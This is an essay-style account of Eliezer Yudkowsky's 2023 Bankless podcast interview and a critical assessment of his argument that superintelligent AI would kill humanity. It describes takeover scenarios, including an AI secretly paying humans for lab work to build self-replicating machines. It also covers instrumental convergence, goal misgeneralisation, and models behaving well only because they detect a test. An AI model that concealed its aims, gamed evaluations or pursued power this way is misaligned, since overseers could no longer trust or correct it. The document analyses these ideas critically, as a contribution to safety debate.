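# The February 2023 Bankless Interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Its Aftermath

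## The podcast, the guest and the state of AI in February 2023

On 20 February 2023 the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless released an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of research into keeping advanced AI under control. The hosts had planned to discuss ChatGPT, then Yudkowsky's worries about AI safety, and finally how AI and crypto might intersect. They dropped the last topic because Yudkowsky had by then told them that humans would probably build an AI that would kill everyone, and that he knew of no plan likely to prevent it.

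### Bankless

Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman founded Bankless in 2020 to teach people to save, lend and invest through blockchains, without a bank. They favoured Ethereum, the largest such network after Bitcoin. Besides the podcast, they ran newsletters, a YouTube channel and a DAO (a decentralised autonomous organisation, in effect a club whose members vote with tokens and keep their treasury on a blockchain). Ten days after the interview, CoinDesk's *Hosts of Bankless Podcast Raising $35M Crypto Venture Fund* (2023) described Bankless as one of the better-known crypto media outlets and reported that the hosts were raising money to invest in young crypto companies. They called their subscribers "citizens", according to Blockworks' *Bankless Enhances Web3 Push With New 2.0 Launch*. Benefits for paying citizens included the debrief, a conversation the hosts recorded straight after an interview.

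At the end of 2022, Bankless (2022) announced that it had passed 30 million downloads and 250,000 newsletter subscribers. A year earlier, Bankless (2021) had reported 1.5 million monthly downloads and claimed fourth place among investing podcasts in the United States. These are the company's own numbers. The regular audience was much smaller than the download counts, because the show released several episodes a week.

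That audience came for crypto. All five shows that Bankless picked as its best of 2022 dealt with it, including a debate on regulation with Sam Bankman-Fried held nine days before his exchange, FTX, collapsed. Guests in January 2023 included Chris Burniske, co-founder of the venture firm Placeholder, and Dan Romero, an early Coinbase employee who had since started a decentralised social network (Bankless, 2023).

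One of the hosts' interests reached beyond finance. In *Ethereum: Slayer of Moloch*, Hoffman wrote about coordination failure, in which everyone acts sensibly and ends up worse off. The blogger Scott Alexander had named such failures "Moloch" in a 2014 essay, and Hoffman reused his example of a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so the waste from all thousand farms wipes out the profit. A filter stops one farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If every owner runs a filter, each earns $700. An owner who then unplugs his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others notice and copy him. Once 400 owners have unplugged, they each earn $600, less than when everyone filtered, and those still running filters earn $300. Even then, no owner gains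 by plugging back in alone.

Hoffman thought Ethereum could break this pattern because it lets people bind themselves with contracts written as programs, which no party can quietly abandon. He wrote that if he had to name the one problem Ethereum exists to solve, it would be human coordination. The hosts were still discussing coordination in early 2023. *Why Can't We Have Nice Things*, a Bankless episode with the former poker professional Liv Boeree, covered nuclear proliferation, the prisoner's dilemma and crypto's own coordination failures seven numbered episodes before Yudkowsky's. When Yudkowsky passed on reports that researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were more worried in private than they could admit in public, Adams called this a Moloch trap, by which the hosts meant a situation where each party's incentives lead to a result that all of them dislike.

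### The moment

OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three months before the interview. Adams, who had been touched by a poem it wrote for him, said it had more than 100 million users. Hoffman mentioned a running joke about people quitting their jobs to found ChatGPT start-ups. In January, Microsoft had announced a further investment in OpenAI, which the press reported as $10 billion. Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and the next day Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a first group of testers.

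Bing's chatbot was the first to alarm many reporters. On 16 February, four days before the Bankless episode came out, Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by capping the length of conversations. OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, was still only rumoured. When OpenAI released it on 14 March, Microsoft confirmed that Bing's chatbot had been running on a version of it all along, so some people had already used GPT-4 without knowing it.

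The Sydney episode is a small example of a problem in *alignment*, the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Microsoft intended to make a search assistant. Nobody there wrote an instruction to court a journalist, and nobody could remove the behavior by deleting a line of code, because of how engineers build such systems.

A chatbot of this kind is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its makers set those numbers by *gradient descent*, which adjusts them step by step to improve the network's score on a task. Suppose the task is to predict the next word of a text, and the half-trained network gives "Paris" a probability of 10% after "The capital of France is". The training program calculates which way to change each number to raise that probability, moves all the numbers slightly that way, and goes on to the next piece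 of text. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the numbers together, L is the size of the error, ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets the length of the step. The engineers choose the task and the measure of error, but they do not write the rules that the finished network follows, and in early 2023 they could work out very few of those rules from the numbers. Yudkowsky repeatedly called the result "giant inscrutable matrices" in the interview.

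Two more terms describe where this technology might lead. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly all the mental work that people can do. A single AGI could keep a company's accounts, learn an unfamiliar programming language and plan a chemistry experiment, without its makers building a new system for each job. *Superintelligence* is AI that beats every human, and humanity as a whole, at all mental tasks. In chess, no person or committee of grandmasters can improve on the moves of the program Stockfish. A superintelligence would have that advantage in science, business, persuasion and war as well.

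### Yudkowsky and his institute

Yudkowsky originally wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It took its present name, usually shortened to MIRI, in 2013, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The founders assumed that a mind more intelligent than ours would also be more moral. According to MIRI (2024), Yudkowsky looked into that assumption, decided it was completely wrong, and by about 2003 had turned the institute towards alignment.

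For some years after that, MIRI mainly worked on building communities of people who cared about reasoning well and about threats to human survival. The best-known result is LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009 and that Adams recommended to his listeners. From 2013 MIRI concentrated on mathematical theory about how an ideal agent would reason and decide, and in 2017 it began a new line of research that involved much more engineering. Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote in December 2020 that the newer research had "largely failed", and MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan and writing down why it thought the situation was so bad.

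The most widely read statement of that mood is Yudkowsky's LessWrong post of 1 April 2022, usually known as "Death with Dignity". He opens by saying that humanity obviously will not solve alignment, and proposes that people work instead on helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. Because of the date, some readers hoped the post was a joke. Yudkowsky endorsed a later comment that the joke was limited to the title and one of the answers in the post.

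Yudkowsky measured "dignity" by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, meaning the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. On that scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 1% counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 91%, since each change multiplies the odds by about ten. Someone who thinks the position nearly hopeless therefore still has a reason to do careful work. The LessWrong post *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* objected to the mindset, even granting the goal. It described the talk of dying as demotivating and questioned whether people in low spirits would do the most to improve the odds. Its alternative, playing to your outs, comes from card games, where a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win.

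By the time of the interview, Yudkowsky had stepped back from research. He told the hosts that he felt burned out after twenty years of the work and was on something of a sabbatical, so he had time for podcasts.

### How far to trust him

Yudkowsky's certainty had already drawn criticism from people who shared much of his concern. A person's *probability of doom* is their estimate of the chance of a disastrous outcome from AI, and the figure means little unless they name the outcome. Someone who gives a 10% chance to human extinction and another 10% to a future in which people survive under the rule of AI systems could give their probability of doom as either 10% or 20%. Yudkowsky meant human extinction, and by 2022 he put its probability close to 100%.

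Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should give that number no more weight than the estimate of any other intelligent person who had studied the subject at length. He based his argument on Yudkowsky's past forecasts. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology (machinery built atom by atom) by 2010 at the latest, with human extinction as the default result. In 2001 he expected his own small team to produce an AI beyond human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers making the decisive breakthrough with little computing power, but progress since then has taken enormous amounts of computing power and data. Yudkowsky also recalls putting the odds of doom at roughly 50% in the early 2010s. Garfinkel objected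 to that estimate because he thought the arguments still had large gaps at the time.

Garfinkel qualified all this heavily. He called the examples cherry-picked, said that a fuller survey would look better for Yudkowsky, noted that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and put the chance that he would want to correct something in the post at about even. After a long discussion, he conceded that he had not done enough to support his main claim about deference. One commenter had replied that anyone who makes large claims in a new field will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have often just claimed less. Garfinkel answered that originality and calibration are separate virtues. Yudkowsky may have been early and right to say that the danger deserved attention, and still be a poor guide to whether the chance of disaster is 5% or 99%.

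I find that answer hard to fault, and it is more relevant to the Bankless episode than to most discussions of AI. Adams admitted in his introduction that he did not know enough to disagree with anything his guest had said. A listener in that position has little to judge by except the guest's confidence and standing, and Garfinkel's examples are a reason to discount the confidence. They are not evidence against the guest's arguments, which have to be assessed separately.

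### Crypto money

Yudkowsky was less of a stranger to this audience than his subject suggests, since crypto wealth had funded a large part of MIRI's work. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced two gifts in May 2021. An anonymous crypto investor, who had given $1.01 million in 2017, gave tokens that MIRI sold for $15.6 million. Under the donor's terms, MIRI could spend up to $2.5 million of the gift each year from 2021 to 2024 and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, gave 1,050 ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $4.4 million at the time. He had previously given more than $1 million.

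The four sums total about $22 million. For comparison, the foundation Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest institutional backer, had given it a total of a little over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum.

Buterin's 2021 gift to MIRI came from joke currencies such as Shiba Inu, whose makers had sent him huge quantities of their tokens as a publicity stunt, assuming he would never sell. *How effective altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate* puts the tokens' peak value at about $13 billion. In May 2021 he began selling them and giving away the proceeds. He gave 13,292 ether to GiveWell, a group that recommends charities, and much less to MIRI.

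Bankless also treated Buterin as something close to a hero. An interview with him headed its list of the best shows of 2022, and another was its second most popular of 2021. Adams suggested a joint episode with Buterin and Yudkowsky, and at the end of the Yudkowsky interview he directed listeners to MIRI's website and mentioned that Buterin was a donor. The two circles also shared reading. The hosts took their idea of Moloch from an essay by Scott Alexander, who had made his name as a writer on LessWrong.

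None of this shows that the donations led to the invitation. Adams said only that he and Hoffman had wanted to do an episode on AI. Yudkowsky was not there to raise funds, either. He thanked the crypto community for its support, but said that he was not sure what he would do with another $50 million, and that MIRI was keeping the last big crypto donation in reserve until it found a use for it that would actually help.

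## The argument Yudkowsky made, and the hosts' and listeners' objections

Adams opened the interview by asking how worried people should be about ChatGPT. Yudkowsky said the danger from ChatGPT itself was zero, because it was not smart enough to do anything really wrong. Users kept finding prompts that got better answers from it, but each discovery improved it only slightly, and taking over the world would require a very large improvement. His argument was about what the same industry would build later.

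Yudkowsky argued, roughly, that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence and that nobody knows how to choose its goals, because training a system does not give it the trainer's aim. Almost any goal that leaves people out would be better achieved by using the matter and energy that people live on. The first serious mistake would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it.

The hosts raised objections as they thought of them, and shortly after the episode came out they put listeners' questions to Yudkowsky in a live Twitter Spaces session. Most of these exchanges return to the claim about training. If engineers could give a superintelligence whatever goals they liked, its abilities would be good, at least for whoever chose the goals.

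### Superintelligence as efficiency

Yudkowsky first distinguished generality, the range of things a mind can do, from superintelligence, which depends on how far an AI surpasses humans. Adams had conflated the two. To illustrate generality, Yudkowsky said that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can look at a beehive and imagine a honeycomb-shaped dam.

To explain what that would be like, Yudkowsky used a comparison suited to an audience of investors. Suppose Microsoft shares trade at $250. In a week they may trade at $230 or $270, so the market's estimate is far from perfect, but somebody with no special knowledge of Microsoft can't tell in which direction it is wrong. Given everything you know, your best guess at the market's error is zero. Yudkowsky calls such a price *efficient relative to you*. He said that if this held for only 90% of prices, you could pick out the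 other 10% and double your money every day, which nobody can do. He allowed for exceptions, such as friends of his who had made money on the fall and recovery of share prices at the start of the COVID pandemic.

Prices are only forecasts, but a superintelligence would also act, and Yudkowsky used the chess engine Stockfish as his example of this. A human who replaces Stockfish's move with another will do worse, even when Stockfish's move is not the best possible. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky set out much of his theory, defines both ideas more precisely. An agent is efficient in its beliefs if it predicts at least as accurately as any human or human institution. It is efficient in its actions if people cannot expect to think of a strategy that would serve the agent's own preferences better than the one it chose, given its options.

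Hoffman concluded that a superintelligence would be an event horizon, past which nobody could predict anything. Yudkowsky disagreed, using the chess engine Stockfish as an example. You would have to play as well as Stockfish to predict each of its moves, but you can safely predict that it will beat you because you know its moves are aimed at winning. Many final positions count as a win, and you can't say which one it will reach. He said his prediction that everyone would be dead was of the same kind. If people were still alive, the superintelligence would have missed some other arrangement of their atoms that it preferred, and he thought expecting that was like expecting Stockfish to blunder.

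The first half of this is sound. If an agent is efficient and has enough options, it will get what it wants, and outsiders can know this without knowing how. But the rules of chess define a win, while Yudkowsky said he had no idea what goals a trained AI would end up with. "Stockfish will win" therefore corresponds to "the superintelligence will get its way". Concluding that "everyone will be dead" requires a separate argument that nearly all the goals it might have are fatal to us.

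Arbital's phrase about available options also matters, because an efficient agent may have no option that wins. Stockfish playing without its queen and both rooks still finds moves that no club player could improve on, but it will probably lose to one. Whether a superintelligence that started out inside a data centre would have a winning move depends on the physical world.

Both examples reappear on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky later wrote with Nate Soares. There, *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* describes an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he liked one of its games. It also draws the lesson that if you can see a flaw in a plan you imagine for something much smarter than you, it can probably see the flaw too and would choose another plan. That is a fair point, but it makes the argument hard to test. If a critic shows that one route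 to disaster is blocked, a defender can always reply that the AI would find another.

### Acting without a body

When Adams asked how people would experience a superintelligence, Yudkowsky said they mostly would not get to observe it, because they would be dead. Adams laughed and said "What?"

Yudkowsky then described a scenario in which a big investment or a better algorithm takes a research laboratory's AI past some threshold, most obviously the ability to write the next AI, and each improvement leads to more. Writers on AI call such a jump from roughly human level to superintelligence within days or months a *fast takeoff*, or "foom". Without revealing itself, the AI pays people to do laboratory work whose purpose they don't understand, and so obtains microscopic machines that copy themselves. When the machines have spread far enough, everyone on Earth dies in the same second. In his own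 interview on the podcast, Robin Hanson doubted that one AI would ever get so far ahead of the rest.

A listener objected on Twitter Spaces that an AI cannot use anybody's atoms without something to act for it in the physical world, and that even Yudkowsky's scenario relied on human hands. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine a civilisation of a billion John von Neumanns, a mathematician famous for his quick mind, thinking 10,000 times faster than people and connected to the internet. He said they would start by getting humans to do things for them, and plenty of humans would be glad to help. Because humans are so slow, they would soon use these first helpers to build something faster.

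Hoffman thought this depended on better robots than anyone had in 2023. Yudkowsky replied that the AI only needed to be able to invent the technology. Humans got ahead of chimpanzees, he argued, by inventing things that did not exist before, rather than by making cleverer use of the grass and trees on the savanna.

To support the claim that such inventions are possible, he cited *Nanosystems* by Eric Drexler, the engineer who proposed building things atom by atom with tiny machines. In September 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal reviewed progress on that idea. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* takes its title from a phrase Yudkowsky used in the interview, and traces it to a tweet he posted in September 2021. Google Scholar had no record of the phrase. But researchers had tried to build with diamond-like materials by pressing atoms into place, a technique called diamondoid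 mechanosynthesis. A group led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started work on it in the early 2000s. They planned to assemble complex structures in bulk by 2023 and to have commercial "nanofactories" by 2030.

They got almost nowhere, and the reasons are instructive. One of their theoretical papers studied a tool meant to set down two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A person laying bricks can let go of a brick, but at this scale the tool has to form a chemical bond with its load and then break it. titotal compares it to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall and ripping your hand away. When the two atoms touch the diamond, they bond to it and the energy of the whole falls by about 3 electronvolts. Pulling the tool away without them then takes about 5 electronvolts. It is cheaper to tear the atoms off again, so they tend to leave with the tool. In the paper's simulation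 with a germanium tip, this happened four times out of five, and with a silicon tip it happened every time. (A later paper by the group reported that the germanium tool worked every time in a better simulation, which titotal found hard to believe.)

Only one laboratory, Philip Moriarty's at the University of Nottingham, tried the experiments. His team spent ten months on diamond and obtained a few blurred images of the surface. Without good images the team could not have told whether it had placed an atom, so it moved to silicon, where it managed to flip a tiny mechanical switch. Moriarty told titotal that the world was a very long way from Yudkowsky's scenario, and that nobody had yet used such probes to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure. Titotal guessed that at the current rate of research, Drexler's nanofactories were at least 60 years off, if they were possible at all.

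A second sceptical review, *grey goo is unlikely*, considers the ways a self-replicating machine might be better than a living cell and finds a problem with each. A machine that melts its building material, as most 3D printers do, cannot keep one part hot and another cool at such a small size. A machine made of rare elements cannot find enough of them in the wild to multiply. Even algae and bacteria often stop growing for lack of iron.

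Yudkowsky replied briefly to titotal that he now preferred to speak of "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of any known way to build it. The new term did not help much, since covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, hold together the molecules of every living thing. In a later exchange, he explained that he had meant the weaker forces that keep a protein folded, and that a material fails at its weakest joint. That reasonably explains why diamond is harder than flesh, but *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* had already shown why a builder sometimes wants weak bonds, which can release when needed.

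A better objection came from a commenter under titotal's post, who accepted that human science would not produce a nanofactory soon but asked whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years. He guessed about 50% for some extremely powerful kind of nanofactory and 5% for one made of diamondoid. titotal thought it very likely that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria was physically possible, but did not know how much more impressive. They disagreed about speed. If the work needs experiments, fast thinking helps only partly. At 10,000 times human speed, an AI that waits a week for a single laboratory result waits about 190 subjective years. The commenter thought that superintelligences with a cooperative country's help could build an automated laboratory in a year or two. titotal expected that to take longer, and doubted that so large a project could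 stay secret.

Yudkowsky's conclusion does not depend on nanotechnology. He offered the nanotechnology scenario as a minimum, a plan that even he could think of, and said that something smarter might find a better one. If the technology would not work, though, he loses his one worked example of how an AI could win. The most frightening details, such as the secrecy and the simultaneous deaths, depend on machines that nobody has shown to be possible. An AI takeover through companies, armies and persuasion would be slower, and people would have more chances to notice it.

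### Indifference

Adams asked why an AI would hate people and want to kill them. Yudkowsky said it would neither hate nor love them. It would care about something else, and it could use the atoms people are made of for that purpose. People would be missing from its *utility function*, the rule by which it scores possible outcomes, because nobody knows how to put them in.

Let R be all the matter and energy within the AI's reach, and h the part tied up in people, their farms and their cities. If the AI's score U rises with the resources it can use, and nothing in U refers to people, then U(R) is greater than U(R − h). An AI that always picks the highest score will take h as well, unless doing so uses more resources than h provides. Philosophers call a more general version of this argument *instrumental convergence*. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so agents with very different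 goals will all seek them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives an academic version of the argument. It assumes that a misaligned AGI is able to dominate humanity, observes that it would have a good instrumental reason to do so, and concludes that it will.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this argument by separating three claims. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second, which is stronger, is that a wide range of agents will therefore pursue power. The third and strongest is that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future. Only the third is enough for a catastrophe, and defenders of the argument mostly offer evidence for the first. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank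 even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

Yudkowsky's answer to the bank example is that Thorstad's scruples are goals about people. An AI without such goals would have no scruples to hold it back. But the conclusion then depends on which goals the AI acquires in training, and pointing out that power is useful doesn't show which goals those will be.

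*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a different objection, that these scenarios assume an intelligent agent pursues one overriding goal, when an agent in an unpredictable world needs many values to stay adaptable. This objection is weaker than it seems, because Yudkowsky expected a trained AI to want thousands or millions of little things. If none of those things involve people, wanting many of them gives the AI no more reason to spare us than wanting one would.

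Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may predict little, because it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what the agent wants. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Yudkowsky's superintelligence is such an agent, so his claim about its indifference is strongest if his claim about its ability is right.

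The hosts and listeners objected mostly to this part of the argument. Adams asked whether an AI might treat us as we treat ants, ignoring us unless we got into the cereal, and later asked the same about animals in general. Yudkowsky replied that people have a use for cows because, although smarter than cows, they cannot yet make meat out of grass. A superintelligence, he said, could design something better than any living thing that natural selection produced, and would need nothing from us. He attributed some people's concern for the welfare of cows and chickens to the particular history of our species, and did not expect it to turn up in an AI by chance.

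This explains why a superintelligence would not keep us as livestock. It does not answer the question about ants, which people have no use for but leave alone because getting rid of them is not worth the trouble. Yudkowsky came closer to answering when another listener asked why the AI could not blast off and leave Earth to us. He said it could if it wanted to, but it would get to colonise the universe slightly earlier if it first used up all the easily accessible energy on Earth's surface. Such a slight gain would be decisive only if the AI had no reason at all to leave Earth to us.

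Yudkowsky accepted that an AI would spare us if it cared about people even a tiny amount. A tiny amount could be enough because Earth catches less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI would give up almost nothing by leaving us our share. But he thought that getting an AI to care a little was the same problem as getting it to care completely. He compared it to a computer that runs DOS, Microsoft's old text-based system, nearly all the time and Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of it, which still requires somebody to write all of Windows 11.

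The comparison works if concern for people has to be engineered on purpose, the way programmers write software, but less well if a mind picks up its wants haphazardly. If training leaves an AI with millions of small wants, none quite what the engineers intended, some weak concern for people might be among them. Yudkowsky's argument requires that concern to be missing or too distorted to help actual people, which he expects because of his account of training.

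### What training leaves inside

Adams asked why it is so hard to give an AI even our basic notions of morality. Yudkowsky answered with the example of human evolution, the only case we know of in which an optimisation process produced general intelligence.

Natural selection worked to a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies of your genes that you and your relatives pass on to later generations. Yudkowsky alluded to an old biologists' joke about laying down one's life for two brothers or eight cousins. A full brother shares half of your genes by descent and a first cousin an eighth, so two brothers or eight cousins add up to one full set. Selection applied this criterion for millions of generations, but the people it produced had no idea of it. Nobody knew about genes until scientists discovered them, and many people thought God had created humans.

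Natural selection gave people drives that happened to lead to more offspring in the conditions of the time. Conditions have since changed, and people still want sex but use condoms. If natural selection had been an engineer with foresight, Yudkowsky said, the thought of a condom would revolt us and men would fight for the right to donate to sperm banks. The same thing happened with food. Our ancestors needed sugar, fat and salt, and they evolved to like honey, strawberries and cooked gazelle. Ice cream, which did not exist then, satisfies those tastes better than any food that did.

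In machine learning terms, modern people are *out of distribution*, because they live in situations unlike those in which natural selection shaped them. Yudkowsky expected something similar from gradient descent, and possibly something worse. A human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so selection had to specify the brain fairly briefly, which favours simple designs. Gradient descent adjusts the network directly rather than through a compact genome, and he thought this left more room for odd and complicated wants. He offered a guess, which he called wild and unreliable, about an AI trained very hard to predict human text. Just as people came to like ice cream, it might come to like tiny things that count as "human" by its own standards and are much easier to predict than people are.

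Yudkowsky said that no law of physics, mathematics or logic guarantees that optimising for a simple criterion produces a mind that wants that criterion. Humans are a counterexample to any such guarantee, and one counterexample is enough to prove his point. It is not enough to prove his larger conclusion, that AI built by present methods will want things that leave no room for us. How far humans drifted from what natural selection "rewarded" is weak evidence of how far a neural network will drift, unless natural selection and neural network training are alike in the ways that matter. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in his written rebuttal that they are not.

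More direct evidence has come from small AI systems. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys themselves, and in an environment with plenty of them it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to chop down trees as fast as possible where trees were abundant, and went on to deforest new places where they were not. The rewards were correct in both cases, and the systems still learned something else. (A faulty reward causes trouble of a different kind: an agent scored on how few dry tomatoes it could see learned to put a bucket over its head.)

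Thorstad accepts that such errors are real but thinks they show too little. The systems that made them were very simple and had narrow experience. A model trained on text about nearly everything can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake, and he expects fewer and smaller errors as AI systems meet a wider range of situations. An AI that slightly overvalues green tea is also misaligned, but a catastrophe requires one that gives almost no weight to the fate of humanity, and nobody has shown training going wrong on that scale.

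Listeners on the Bankless chat server had a more hopeful idea. AI systems learn from human-produced data, which is full of human values, so perhaps an AI cannot avoid absorbing them. Yudkowsky called this a distant glimmer of hope. An AI that predicts people well must understand a good deal about them, including how they decide what is right, but understanding a value is different from acting on it. Somebody would have to find morality within everything the AI knows about people and put that part in charge of its plans. He doubted that morality would be a distinct part of that knowledge. An alien scientist who wanted to predict human behaviour would need to understand our hopes, fears and habits, but would have no particular reason to label one circuit in the brain "morality".

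In a small experiment, Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, saying that its aim was to end suffering and save lives. Thorstad takes this as a sign that future systems will not pursue a badly worded goal to disastrous ends. The result is evidence against the old picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's argument, because he had already granted that such a model would know what people think is right. He doubted whether that knowledge would govern a far more powerful system in situations unlike anything in its training, and a chat about a hypothetical cannot show that.

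### Two strawberries

Yudkowsky did not think anyone could get a powerful AI to make a copy of a strawberry that is identical down to the cells without destroying the world as a side effect. He insisted that the difficulty does not lie in the subtlety of human values, because it arises even with a goal this modest.

He chose a task that requires an AI clever enough to invent new technology, since nobody can build a strawberry cell by cell. An engineer therefore cannot make the problem easier by making the AI stupid. The task also requires the AI to do nothing else. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* uses a different example, an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink, to explain what can go wrong with that requirement. The AI should not fill the universe with tiny pink cars, paint everything pink in case some of it turns out to be a car, or use nanotechnology that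 goes on copying itself after the last car is done.

These mistakes have a common source. Suppose an AI maximises the probability that there are two identical strawberries on a plate. It copies the strawberry and is 99.9% sure that it has succeeded. It could raise this to 99.99% by checking again with better instruments, and slightly more by guarding the plate against anyone who might knock it over. Each improvement is smaller than the last but still raises the probability, and the goal includes no stopping point. People stop because they have other things to do and a sense of what the person asking would want. An engineer has to get something equivalent into the AI, which again requires controlling what training puts inside it.

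The strawberry is therefore more of an illustration than a separate premise. It shows that choosing a modest goal would not avoid the danger if engineers cannot control an AI's goals. The test may also be harder to pass than survival requires, because a good AI could fail it. Nearly two people die every second, and an AI that cared about them might be unwilling to copy a piece of fruit and then sit idle. Yudkowsky's own standard for survival was low: he had written in 2022 that he would accept a powerful AI that did one world-changing piece of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

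Adams, voicing what he called the questions of his inner ten-year-old, asked why we could not build many good AIs to fight a bad one. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows how to build a good one, and that the first very powerful AI would be bad and would kill everyone before anybody worked out how to improve on it. The first part of this reply repeats his claim about training. The second part assumes that one system gets far ahead of all others, which Hanson disputes. If there were many superintelligences instead, Yudkowsky expects they would bargain with each other and leave humanity out. That argument again requires all of them to be indifferent to us, since a single one that cared could bargain on our behalf.

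The objection that has held up best, raised near the end of the listener session, was that we could ask an almost superintelligent AI how to solve alignment. Yudkowsky replied that this was circular, because if the AI were motivated to give a true answer, we would already have solved the problem. He added that alignment would be one of the worst tasks to hand over, because it involves computers, human psychology, hostile people and rival AI systems all at once. If he could trust an AI with one job, he would choose something narrower, such as a problem in nanotechnology. It would also be hard to tell whether the AI was lying about alignment, since people can check a claim about the strength of sapphire far more easily.

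As of 2026, the leading AI laboratories use AI models throughout their alignment research anyway. Models write much of the code for the experiments, pose as users who try to provoke a new model into misbehaving, and grade the resulting transcripts, which are too numerous for people to read. Researchers also work on *scalable oversight*, methods that use AI to help people judge AI work too hard for them to check alone.

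This avoids the circle because it begins with models weak enough for people to catch many of their mistakes, rather than with a superintelligence, in the hope that each generation will help to check the next. Yudkowsky's question about lying is harder to answer. When a model becomes better at alignment research than its supervisors, a dishonest or mistaken proposal may look as good to them as a sound one, and a second model that shares the fault will not report it.

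### No second attempt

Yudkowsky argued that most hard problems look easy at first. He cited the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers thought that ten researchers could make real progress in two months on getting machines to use language and improve themselves. ChatGPT came about 70 years later. He did not blame the organisers, two of whom he had met and did not consider idiots. He thought scientists usually learn that a problem is hard by trying clever ideas and watching them fail, and that humanity would solve alignment this way if it had 50 years and unlimited retries. But he said the first team to be badly wrong about a superintelligence would kill everyone, leaving no one to learn from the failure.

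Yudkowsky thought a field in that position needs the *security mindset*, the habit of looking for the ways a system will fail under attack before trusting it. An ordinary programmer protects a computer with passwords, while a more careful one assumes that a thief will get the password file and stores the passwords only in a scrambled form that nobody can unscramble. He thought that even the critics who knew his arguments well mostly lacked this habit.

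He also expected no useful warning. He said superintelligence would kill everyone before weaker AI systems had killed a million people. As evidence he cited the game of Go, where programs reached the level of professionals, beat the world champion about a year later, and after roughly another year were superseded by a program that taught itself from scratch in three days. He said current systems were weak, and that if the first dangerous one did not improve fast enough to kill everyone, somebody would build another that did.

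This premise is beyond dispute if it means only that some AI system will be the first that could kill everyone, and that if it does, nobody gets another try. But in that sense it doesn't establish how likely the first try is to go well. Engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt, after long practice on smaller versions.

Yudkowsky's argument needs the stronger claim that practice on weaker AI will not prepare us, which he had defended in writing in 2022. Safe training has to use systems that cannot yet do great harm, and their good behaviour must then carry over to a system with far greater abilities and options. Some problems may appear only at that point. A weak system never faces a real chance to defeat its makers, so nobody can observe what it would do with one. A strong system may understand that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. These difficulties are serious,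 but how serious depends on how much more capable the new system is. If AI improves gradually, each generation resembles the next closely enough to teach something about it. If it jumps, as in a fast takeoff, the lessons may be out of date when they are needed. Go is weak evidence that AI will jump in ability generally, because a Go program can play millions of games against itself and get an exact result from each one, while scientists and generals cannot practise that way.

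Hoffman hoped that human ingenuity might produce a solution nobody could see yet. Yudkowsky said that this was the only hope left and the one he was pursuing, but he compared it to hoping that a patient with stage four cancer will suddenly recover. He said that newcomers to alignment mostly reinvented the same few bad solutions, and that far more talent was going into the easier job of making AI more capable. He also didn't take much comfort in the possibility that he was wrong, because it would be surprising if a mistake in building your first rocket made it fly twice as high on half the fuel.

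That is a good point about people who build rockets. But Yudkowsky was like someone predicting that the rocket will explode, and that prediction can be wrong because the rocket flies safely. His analogy helps him only if one already agrees that safety is a small target that errors will tend to miss.

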